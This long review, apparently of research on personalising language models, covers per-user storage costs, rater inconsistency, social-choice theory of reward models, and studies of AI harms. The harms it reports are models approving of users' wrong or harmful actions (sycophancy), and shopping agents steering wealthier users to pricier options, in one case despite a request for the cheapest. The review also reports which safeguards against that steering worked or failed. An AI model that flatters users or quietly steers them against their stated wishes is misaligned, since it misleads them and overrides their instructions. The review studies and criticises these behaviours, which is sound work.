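Personalisation can work because people are alike, even among diverse users. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) reasons that users with similar preferences benefit more from sharing one small set of trained parameters. This is compatible with diversity if people differ in only a few ways and the raters between them cover all of those ways. For example, a million users whose tastes vary along six dimensions would be easy to describe and, with suitable raters, possible to learn about. Real preference data may not cover all the ways people differ, since independent tests have found little personal variation in it.

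Another way around the problem is to use a method that accepts text. A new user can write that caution matters to them, and a language model can already interpret that statement.

### The cost of each user

Eight weights per user, stored as four-byte numbers, take 32 bytes. For a billion users that is 32 GB, which fits in the memory of one server. Barreto and colleagues point out that the weights could also be fitted locally, with modest resources, while the shared features are trained centrally.

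An adapter is much larger. It leaves a language model's large parameter tables unchanged and stores corrections to some of them, each as a pair of thin tables that are multiplied together. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers. Correcting two such tables in each of a model's 32 layers takes 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 MB at two bytes each.

The next table compares these with text profiles, using the lengths from POPI's test on explanations and assuming about four bytes of text per token.

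| Stored for each user | Size | For a billion users | Extra work for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weights | 32 bytes | 32 GB | Scoring possible responses |
| Short summary | 0.2 KB | 0.2 TB | Reading 53 tokens |
| Raw preference pairs | 13 KB | 13 TB | Reading 3,175 tokens |
| Adapter | 8.4 MB | 8,400 TB | Loading the adapter |

A large company could store any of these, and adapters don't all need to be in memory at once. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) cites S-LoRA, which serves thousands of adapters on a single graphics processor, but acknowledges that memory bandwidth and new users remain difficult. It is harder to train a billion adapters and retrain them as people give more feedback. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method avoids this by training one adapter for each value, so 19 adapters can serve everybody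 in different combinations.

When preferences are stored as text, the main burden is that the model must reread them for every request. If a billion people each made one request a day, the model would have to read over three trillion extra tokens daily to process their raw preference pairs. POPI's summaries would cut that by a factor of 60. The system could save the model's intermediate results instead of recomputing them, but in a 32-layer model of the older design assumed above, these take up about half a megabyte per token, or 1.7 GB for one user's pairs. Newer designs need less.

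Longer personal prompts do not reliably produce better answers either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with nine stored facts about them and one without. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. When the prompt told the model to use the facts where appropriate, people preferred the personalised answer in 39% of comparisons and the unpersonalised one in 42%. When the prompt encouraged the model to use the facts as much as possible, they preferred the personalised answer in 35% and the unpersonalised one in 49%. The researchers selected questions where the facts changed the answer substantially, so these percentages may not hold for ordinary requests.

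The eight weights seem to need almost no resources partly because they only score responses, and generating those responses takes separate computation. The reward-guided decoding that Rezk and colleagues tested needs a reward model running alongside the language model during generation. Another option is to generate many responses and keep the one that scores highest for the user. When Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 responses, selection was better with their personalised model than with a pooled one, and the advantage grew with the number of responses. But generating 40 responses takes about 40 times as much compute as generating one, on every request.

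### People who change their answers

More data from a person helps only to the extent that their answers are consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured consistency by asking ten participants to judge 75 pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where their preference had been slight.

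These repeat rates imply a limit on how well any model can predict people's choices. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time answers the same way twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so even a perfect model could predict only 80% of their choices. This assumes every pair is equally uncertain. If people were certain about some pairs and guessed on the rest, the limit would be as low as 68%. Dong and colleagues assumed about 90%, which now looks optimistic, although with 75 judgements the margin of error is at least 11 points. Participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so their answers might have looked more consistent if they had been forced to choose.

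Random inconsistency also slows learning. By the formula used earlier for triplet questions, an answer that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits, so the system needs three to four times as many answers as it would from a perfectly consistent person.

The same study casts doubt on the theorem's assumption of a clear best response. Although the researchers had picked pairs that differed a lot, only 291 of the 821 judgements they kept were clear preferences, and 148 were ties. Choosing the slightly worse of two similar responses does the user little harm. But without a fixed margin, the proof no longer guarantees that mistakes stop or that $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ choices are enough.

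Some inconsistency in annotators' answers does not average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators' answers had varied randomly around the same views as everyone else's, removing them should have changed much less. The result shows that the way some people answer can bias a large dataset. It does not prove that those annotators had no real preferences, because they may have held different views.

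Ghafouri and colleagues separate weak preferences from answers with no preference behind them. Somebody who picks the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth learning. If the choice depends on which response came first, it reflects no preference, but a personalised model may still record one. The researchers also cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people asked about some political issues months apart gave almost random answers. Collecting more of those answers would increase a system's confidence in an opinion that the person doesn't hold.

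Real changes in a user's values also limit how much data can help, because old answers reflect values the user has since changed. Suppose one answer measures a weight with a variance of 4, the lowest variance possible from a single choice between two responses that differ by one unit on a feature. If the weight also drifts at random by about 0.1 over every hundred answers, the variance of the best possible estimate levels off at about 0.02, however many answers the user gives. Without drift, 200 answers would be enough to reach that variance.

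How a system should handle a preference depends on how quickly that preference changes. Gârbacea argues that preferences about communication style and subject matter are fairly stable, while risk tolerance and the desire for detail vary with the situation. Gârbacea therefore suggests storing the stable preferences in trained parameters and handling the others in the prompt. This division is plausible, but Gârbacea offers no measurements to support it, and a three-day retest is too short to provide them.

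## Can an agent fit one person closely and still be safe and honest with them?

The simple agents that learned ten human values did harm while they were learning. A system that has learned a person's preferences can also do harm. If developers trained it on that person's approval, it may have learned to please the person. It may also use what it knows about the person for a purpose they did not choose. Both can happen in a model with no personalisation tax and no loss of general ability.

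### How approval teaches flattery

Suppose a personalised reward model scores responses on two features, agreement with the user and accuracy, and learns weights of 1.5 and 1 for them from the user's past choices. When the user is right, the accurate response also agrees with them, so it scores 2.5 and the system chooses it. When the user is wrong, the agreeing response scores 1.5 and the accurate one scores 1, so the system agrees with the user. If this user is right 90% of the time, the system answers accurately 90% of the time, but it fails on every question where the user needs correcting.

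With these weights, the user picks the response that agrees with them in 62% of the cases where they are wrong. A model that predicts this choice scores higher on held-out accuracy, so that measure would not reveal the problem.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A pooled reward model can learn it too, because many people like to hear that they are right. Personalisation adds information about what a particular user believes and how much they like being agreed with. According to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, a chatbot that stores details about a user during long conversations can become more likely to mirror the user's views, which makes its answers less accurate.

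### Fitting advice to values and facts to beliefs

In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's festival question, an adviser could reasonably recommend the water-sports show to an organiser who cares most about excitement and recommend against it to one who cares most about nature. The likely harm to the seagrass and nesting birds is the same in both cases, and both organisers need to know about it.

A simple test would be for developers to give a system the same question with two different user profiles and compare the answers. The recommendation may change, but the factual claims should not. The test would miss some answers that mislead by omission. For example, the first organiser's answer could leave out the birds and still contain only true sentences.

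Questions about a person's own conduct are harder to classify. Whether someone was right to shout at a colleague depends partly on values, so there is no fact to check the answer against. People often ask chatbots questions of this kind, and the best evidence on flattery concerns these questions.

### How often models approve, and what approval does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They measured how often a model explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do, as a share of the responses that took a clear position. They used three collections of messages:

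- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 points higher on average.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the community had judged every writer to be in the wrong. The models approved in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

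In the study's headline result, models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of these three numbers, so it is best read as a gap in percentage points. The models are now several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the Reddit community had judged the writer to be wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The table compares people who received approving responses with those who received disapproving ones.

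| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic setting, but they came from a single conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

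Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the approving responses 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Many described the approving model as objective or fair. Personalising a model on these ratings would have taught it to give approving responses.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves, rather than approval making them more confident. The study shows that approval is a poor training signal for this kind of advice, but it did not test whether a personalised model flatters more than a general one, because the models were given no information about the participants beyond the conflict.

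### Disagreement has its own risks

Making a model more willing to disagree could help, but people may give in to it too easily. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion, but some participants believed they were talking to another person and others to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

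This seems to be because people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. They therefore make fewer arguments for their own side and leave the other side's arguments unanswered.

Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of approval was the same whether participants believed a reply came from a person or from an AI. The two results are compatible because participants in Cheng's experiment only read a reply and could not argue with it, whereas Tomaino's effect depends on how much people argue back.

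A personalised agent can therefore disagree most safely on questions where the user can check the evidence. If it argues against the user on a matter of taste or values, it may move them towards a view that nobody has reason to think is better for them. It could instead state the opposing case once and ask what the user thinks of it.

### Agents that spent more for wealthier users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco studied a case in which an agent's knowledge of its user could work directly against the user's instructions. They ran 325,000 trials with 13 models acting as shopping assistants for 32 fictional users.

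The 32 users, all called Alex, differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, each of which had two settings. Every combination appeared once, so half of the users were wealthy, and wealth was unrelated to the other four characteristics. Each agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. Prices were the same for everyone, so an agent could change what a user would pay only by recommending different options.

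The researchers measured the gap

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{wealthy}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{low income}\,]$$

where $p$ is the average price of the five recommendations. Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to wealthier users in every category where their results were reliable. The table gives the gaps in US dollars for some of the 13 models when the agent could look up everything in the user's profile.

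| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 284 | 3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 217 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 176 | 151 | 2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 141 | 133 | 3,827 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | 191 | 1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 122 | 763 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | 56 | 1,622 |

(The missing figure is for a category in which the model too often invented options that were not on the list.)

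The agents raised the prices they recommended to wealthy users by more than they lowered them for low-income users. Compared with an agent given no information about its user, they recommended wealthy users flights that cost $85 more and low-income users flights that cost $51 less. Recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for wealthy users and $14 a month less for low-income users. Since half of the users were wealthy, giving the agents personal information raised the average recommended price by $17 for flights and $79 a month for insurance.

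A wealthy traveller may well prefer a more expensive direct flight, so a larger bill is not always a worse result. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their figures cannot show who was worse off when the user expressed no preference about price. But the agents were guessing users' preferences from their wealth, and many wealthy people are careful with money. Their past choices would show this better than their wealth does.

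The case is clearer when a user asks for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users, a gap of $208, and rarely mentioned that it had weighed anything against price. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, the model with the largest gaps overall. So stating a preference removed most of the steering in two of the three models for which the paper reports this comparison, but almost none of it in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

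### Which safeguards worked

The researchers tried several ways to prevent the steering:

1. **Blocking financial information.** This nearly eliminated the gap. On flights, gaps of 92 to 198 dollars fell to between −1 and 17 dollars.
2. **Setting a price limit in numbers.** This brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the exception.
3. **Blocking other personal information.** This usually failed, and sometimes made the gap larger. When GPT-5.5 could not see the user's employment, its insurance gap grew by 40%.
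4. **Limiting how many emails the agent could read.** With the profile removed and only the inbox available, Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of 59 dollars on flights after it had access to every email, and 248 dollars when it could open only two. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. It nearly always opened the two emails about money first, so a limit of two left it with little else to go on.

The first safeguard is harder to apply in practice than in the experiment, where financial details were in a separate field that the researchers could switch off. In a real inbox, they are scattered across bank statements, receipts and messages from employers. Blocking them would also stop an agent from helping someone on a tight budget who had not thought to mention it.

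Users can set a numerical limit themselves, and anyone can check whether the agent kept to it. The researchers suspect that some models treat "cheapest" as meaning the cheapest option suitable for someone like the user, even though the word should be as clear as a number.

GPT-5-nano found the users' financial information but made little use of it when recommending flights, so an agent that can see this information will not necessarily use it to steer users. In Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*, two of the researchers argue that safeguards should therefore cover how an agent uses information as well as what it can see. They have not yet tested such a safeguard, for example an instruction not to profile the user.

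The users were fictional, and all were either wealthy or in financial trouble, which probably made the signal stronger than it would be in most people's data. Each trial was a single request, so users couldn't reject an expensive suggestion and ask again.

### A narrower range of choices

An agent could follow every instruction and still change the mix of things in a person's life. Suppose someone chooses comedies 60% of the time and documentaries 40% of the time. An agent that always picks the likelier option will choose only comedies and match 60% of the person's choices. An agent that chooses at random in the person's own proportions will match only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), so the agent that eliminates documentaries scores higher on predictive accuracy.

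Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Columbia Business School, looked for this kind of narrowing in *The Basic B**** Effect*. They took the archived Facebook profiles of 1,000 Americans and paired up pages that each person followed. GPT-4o then chose one page from each pair. The generic version had no information about the person, while the personalised version had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts.

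Both versions favoured popular pages, which made people's choices less distinctive, but personalisation reduced this effect by more than half. The personalised version also concentrated its choices on fewer topics than the generic version did, and it chose pages whose followers had more similar personalities.

All these differences were small. The comparison also has a weakness, because its baseline was a random choice from each pair, and anyone with consistent tastes, including the user, would probably have chosen a narrower set. The profiles also date from 2007 to 2012.

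A second study was a fairer test because 348 people made their own choices. Each person picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and the agents picked the same number for them. This time the personalised agent had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. Its choices were more distinctive than the person's own and covered topics just as evenly, but were somewhat more alike in content. The generic agent's choices were far more conventional than people's own and slightly more varied. Personalisation therefore kept people distinct from one another, but modestly reduced variety on one of the two measures.

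Narrowing was worse when the agent picked items one at a time instead of all together, and when it knew the person's previous choices, of films for example, instead of a general summary. Yet those previous choices were the only information that helped the agent's picks reflect which people had unusual or varied tastes, especially when it picked everything at once. Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how adventurous an agent should be. That seems sensible for films, but a setting that users have to find and change would probably do less for news or political reading, where people may not notice what they are missing.

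### Who decides what a user may change?

Users can correct some of these problems themselves, for example by setting a price limit. Other problems need limits that do not depend on what a user likes, and the companies that develop the models currently set most of those limits.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that the Spec covers conflicting instructions, the bounds within which models operate, and default behaviour in areas including honesty, factuality, personality and style. It also introduces tests of how well models follow the Spec, which matter because written limits protect people only if models follow them.

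Personalisation can change a model's defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for anything else, but not its bounds, which hold whatever the user prefers. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier revision, OpenAI promised both more room for customisation and guardrails against real harm. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a major revision, describes the spec's structure as a chain of command with five levels, supplemented by specific rules for safety and performance. In such a chain, a user's wishes count only where no higher level has settled the matter.

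Anthropic's comparable document for Claude asks for honest feedback on creative work, which users may need most when they would least enjoy it.

One argument for giving users wide freedom is that a developer's defaults are not neutral. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests, the defaults suited people who put others first better than they suited ambitious people. Ambition is not harmful in itself, and ambitious people deserve advice that takes their priorities seriously as much as anyone else does. Tight limits would also let a few companies decide which values hundreds of millions of people may see reflected in their agents.

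The case for tighter limits is that a person's choices are evidence only about that person. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the agent has no preference data from the other party. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person's point of view. A user's approval is also weak evidence of the user's own interests, since participants trusted the model that had made them less willing to repair their relationships and wanted to use it again. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will fix this on their own, because flattery keeps users coming back. They propose that regulators require tests for flattery before a model is released.

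These arguments mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Freedom to fit the person is most valuable for tone, level of detail and the priorities behind advice. Limits are most needed for factual claims, effects on other people, and inferences that would override an explicit instruction.

Risks that fall only on the user are harder to handle. Someone with savings and no dependants may want encouragement to leave a safe job, and a system that always urged caution would impose its developer's attitude to risk. The same encouragement could ruin another user. A fixed rule would treat both users the same, so a system would have to learn how much risk each user accepts.

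### Learning preferences and risks together

*Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2025) presents a method that attempts something close to this. It gives the example of a user who dislikes sharing their real-time location but wants to keep their family updated. A model might suggest an app that sends a location pin on arrival. That fits the literal request, but the app logs the user's movements, which somebody who values privacy would probably dislike even more.

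The method trains a model to notice such problems while it reasons:

1. Language models playing a panel of experts work through 3,000 pairs of a preference and a question, on 20 topics such as health and personal finance. Another model comments on each step of their reasoning and scores it for how well it fits the user and avoids risk.
2. A reward model learns to write these comments and then give the score.
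3. The model being trained writes five answers to each question. The reward model scores every step, and training makes the better steps more likely.

The third step compares each score $r$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores at the same point in the five answers:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If five steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the best step gets an advantage of 1.9 and the three weakest each get −0.6. Scoring only finished answers would give no guidance when all five answers earned the same mark, even if one had spotted a risk the others missed.

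The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 300 new questions. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, judged the answers.

| Method | Followed the stated preference | Addressed a deeper preference | Contained a misleading suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.0% | 6.7% | 76.0% |
| Prompted to reason step by step | 59.7% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Trained to imitate good examples | 83.3% | 75.0% | 34.7% |
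| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 83.7% | 70.3% | 30.7% |
| Li and colleagues' full method | 84.7% | 76.3% | 32.3% |

All three kinds of training cut misleading suggestions by more than half. On this measure, the full method did no better than reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model (they differed by five answers out of 300) and only slightly better than simple imitation. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on examples that discuss risks, rather than from scoring each step.

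On a second benchmark, the full method gave misleading suggestions in 21.0% of answers, compared with 20.3% for prompting the model to reason step by step. People also rated ten-turn conversations from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the user. The full method averaged 3.92, and the next-best method averaged 3.86.

Each question also came with a written description of a person's preferences, so the model did not have to infer them from the person's choices. Language models had decided what someone with those preferences would consider risky. Nearly a third of the trained model's answers still contained a misleading suggestion, so a system like this would also need fixed limits.

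## If one model must serve people who disagree, how should their values be combined?

Some limits apply to every user, so they need a single answer even when users disagree about them. Defaults also need a single answer, because a system has to respond to a new user's first question before it has learned anything about them. These defaults may matter for a long time, since even 50 choices from a new user did not improve Eldagla and colleagues' predictions.

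Some decisions cannot be personalised. A hospital can give a donated kidney to only one patient, and a self-driving car must either swerve or stay on course, whatever each person on the road would prefer. Giving each person a separate agent would not remove such conflicts, since the agents would still have to settle on one outcome.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Ordinary RLHF already applies one of its rules, although nobody designed it as a voting system.

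### The voting rule inside RLHF

The Borda rule scores each response by the average chance that a person prefers it to another candidate. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score independently of the others. Training stops improving the model when each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A response's predicted win rate rises with the model's score for it, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

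Suppose 60% of users prefer a to b and b to c, and the other 40% prefer b to c and c to a.

| Response | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks b first, although most people prefer a. Without the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, RLHF trains it to write b every time. A defender of the Borda count would say that b is nobody's last choice, while critics say it favours bland compromises.

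Without c, a would have won by 60% to 40%. If c is a clumsier paraphrase of b, including it in the data changed the winner without giving anyone a new option. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but developers then have to decide what counts as close.

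Some developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning. The model then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise contests they win, so response a comes first.

Real reward models also score all responses with the same parameters, which can cause a worse failure. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model with linear weights on fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better. Training optimises the fit across all comparisons, so the model may misrank the unanimous pair if that improves the fit on others.

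### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Sometimes no response would win a majority vote against each of the others. If a third of users rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b, then two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. Whichever response the model gives, two-thirds of users would prefer a particular alternative.

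A maximal lottery is a mix of responses that no other mix beats. When one response is drawn from the lottery and one from any other mix, people will on average prefer the lottery's response at least half the time. In the cycle above, the lottery gives each response a one-third chance. In the earlier example, it always chooses a, because a beats both b and c.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a language model. It uses a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, so it does not need to score all responses on one scale. The language model plays a game against versions of itself and gets a higher reward when people would prefer its response to its opponent's. If the list of responses is fixed and there is no penalty for moving away from a reference model, the solution of this game is the maximal lottery.

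### What comparisons leave out

Both methods count how often people prefer a response, but a designer may care about how much it benefits them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the difference this makes. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that a user prefers x to y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

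where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ measures how sharply choices follow utilities. Distortion is the best average utility a single model could have given these users, divided by the average utility the method actually gives them, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible.

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer response b (utility 0.1, against 0 for a) and 40% strongly prefer response a (1, against 0 for b). The average utility is 0.40 for a and 0.06 for b. At β = 5, people with the slight preference choose b only 62% of the time, while the others almost always choose a, so a wins about 62% of all comparisons. At β = 50, nearly everyone chooses consistently, however slight their preference. Response b then wins about 60% of comparisons, and both RLHF and Nash learning produce b despite its lower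 average utility. Response b starts winning most comparisons at a β of about 16.

We can't tell from the win rate alone which response is better for users on average. If 59.6% of users strongly preferred b and the rest strongly preferred a, the comparisons would look the same, and b would be the right choice.

### The loss that no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

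$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. Nash learning attains this bound exactly. Without the closeness constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of it, and grows at least in proportion to β, or about twice as fast as Nash learning's.

| β | Unavoidable, and attained by Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without the constraint |
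|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof that the loss is unavoidable uses a good response hidden among many ordinary ones. At β = 5, suppose 20% of users have a utility of 1 for the good response and 0 for everything else. The other 80% have a utility of 0 for it and 0.1 for each ordinary response. The minority's strong preference then balances the majority's mild one, so every pair splits 50–50. The good response has an average utility of 0.20 and each ordinary one 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5, but the data don't show which response is good.

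The proof for Nash learning is also short. On the relevant range, two straight lines bound the logistic curve, which gives

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14 u(x) - \ell\, u(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

Let x come from the Nash model and y from the best possible mix, and average over users. The Nash model wins at least half the time against any mix, so the left side is at least zero. The best average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash model's, and this factor equals the bound above.

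The distortion depends on β. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might, 1% of the time, pick the worst possible response over the best. That implies a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34, so Nash learning would guarantee at least 43% of the best average utility. Most populations should do better than this worst case.

### When the model must stay close to its starting point

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best model within that limit, but RLHF can do exponentially worse as β grows. A version of Gölz and colleagues' example with β = 10 shows why.

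| Users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original model writes a half the time, b half the time and c almost never. Under the limit, training can shift the model freely between a and b but can't make c common. The best the trained model can do is write a, which gives an average utility of 0.1.

Suppose, though, that in the training data a and b face c thousands of times more often than they face each other. Both nearly always lose to c, but b beats it 0.10% of the time, because of the tiny minority, and a only 0.06%. The reward model therefore scores b above a, so RLHF makes the language model write b, and the average utility falls to 0.001, a hundredth of what was possible. Nash learning would compare a with b directly and choose a, which wins 73% of the time.

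The example needs a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme reward scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as β times a measure of the mismatch. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. According to the paper's summary for general readers, the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

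Developers can keep the mismatch small by asking people to compare the model's own responses. The exponential result is therefore a much better reason to collect data carefully than to abandon RLHF.

### Knowing who gave which answer

Asking each user for a second comparison can reveal a good response that single comparisons hide. In the example with the hidden good response, suppose each user compares one response with two others. An ordinary response beats two other ordinary ones 25% of the time, the same as the chance of winning two coin tosses. The good response beats two ordinary ones about 31% of the time, because its supporters choose it both times. These figures assume that a user's random errors on the two pairs are independent.

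Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences, provided the method tracks who gave which answers. For methods that don't track this, including ordinary RLHF and Nash learning, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound holds however many comparisons each user gives. Recording who made which choices can therefore improve even a model that treats everyone the same.

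If the system also has information about the user it is serving, it can do better than any fixed mix. Suppose half of all users have a utility of 1 for option a and 0 for option b, and the other half have the reverse. Any fixed mix of the two options gives an average utility of 0.5, while a system that can distinguish the two types of user gives everyone 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. The method keeps one mix of responses per group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for that user's groups. Each comparison from a user updates all of those mixes. Training a separate model for every combination of memberships would split the data too finely, since ten groups can form up to 1,024 combinations. With enough data, the method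 meets Gölz and colleagues' bound in every group at once. If a group's members share a favourite response that the closeness limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The table shows the distortion for whichever of six groups fared worst.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-aware method | 1.08 |
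| A coffee chosen at random, with no training | 1.12 |
| The same method, treating everyone as one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Both methods that learned one mix for everybody raised the average but left several groups worse off than untrained random choice did. The researchers call the study exploratory, and they chose the groups partly by looking at a held-out sample of the ratings. The method also needs a list of groups in advance, and it cannot help with a decision that must be the same for everyone.

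### Aims a designer could choose

Distortion takes for granted that the highest average utility is the goal. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) rejects this and maximises the reward of the group that does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\; R_g(\pi)$$

Here $R_g(\pi)$ is group g's average reward from model $\pi$, and the full objective also subtracts the usual closeness penalty. The motive is egalitarian, since the overall average can be high even when a minority gets almost nothing. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) takes a middle course by maximising the whole population's reward while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum.

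Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, put such aims into one framework. Like PReF, it assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of shared features. For each decision z between two options, let $d_z$ be the difference between their features and $p_z$ the chance that the model picks the first. The model's impact is the average

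$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,d_z\big]$$

and a person with weights $w_n$ gains $w_n \cdot \psi$ compared with a system that tosses a coin. Suppose a model picks a brief response over a cautious one 90% of the time. With features for brevity and caution, its impact is 0.4 × (1, −1) = (0.4, −0.4). A user with weights (2, −1) gains 1.2 and a user with weights (−2, 1) loses 1.2.

Each person's welfare is linear in the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set, so maximising average welfare is a standard optimisation problem. Guaranteeing a person or group a minimum level of welfare adds a linear constraint. The solution with these guarantees is the same as the one found by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

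The earlier example, with 60% of users slightly preferring b and 40% strongly preferring a, shows how much the choice of aim matters.

| Aim | How often the system picks a | Utility for the 40% | Utility for the 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Nobody worse off than with a coin toss | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| A random person decides | 40% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
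| Best result for the worst-off group | 9% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The majority decides | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

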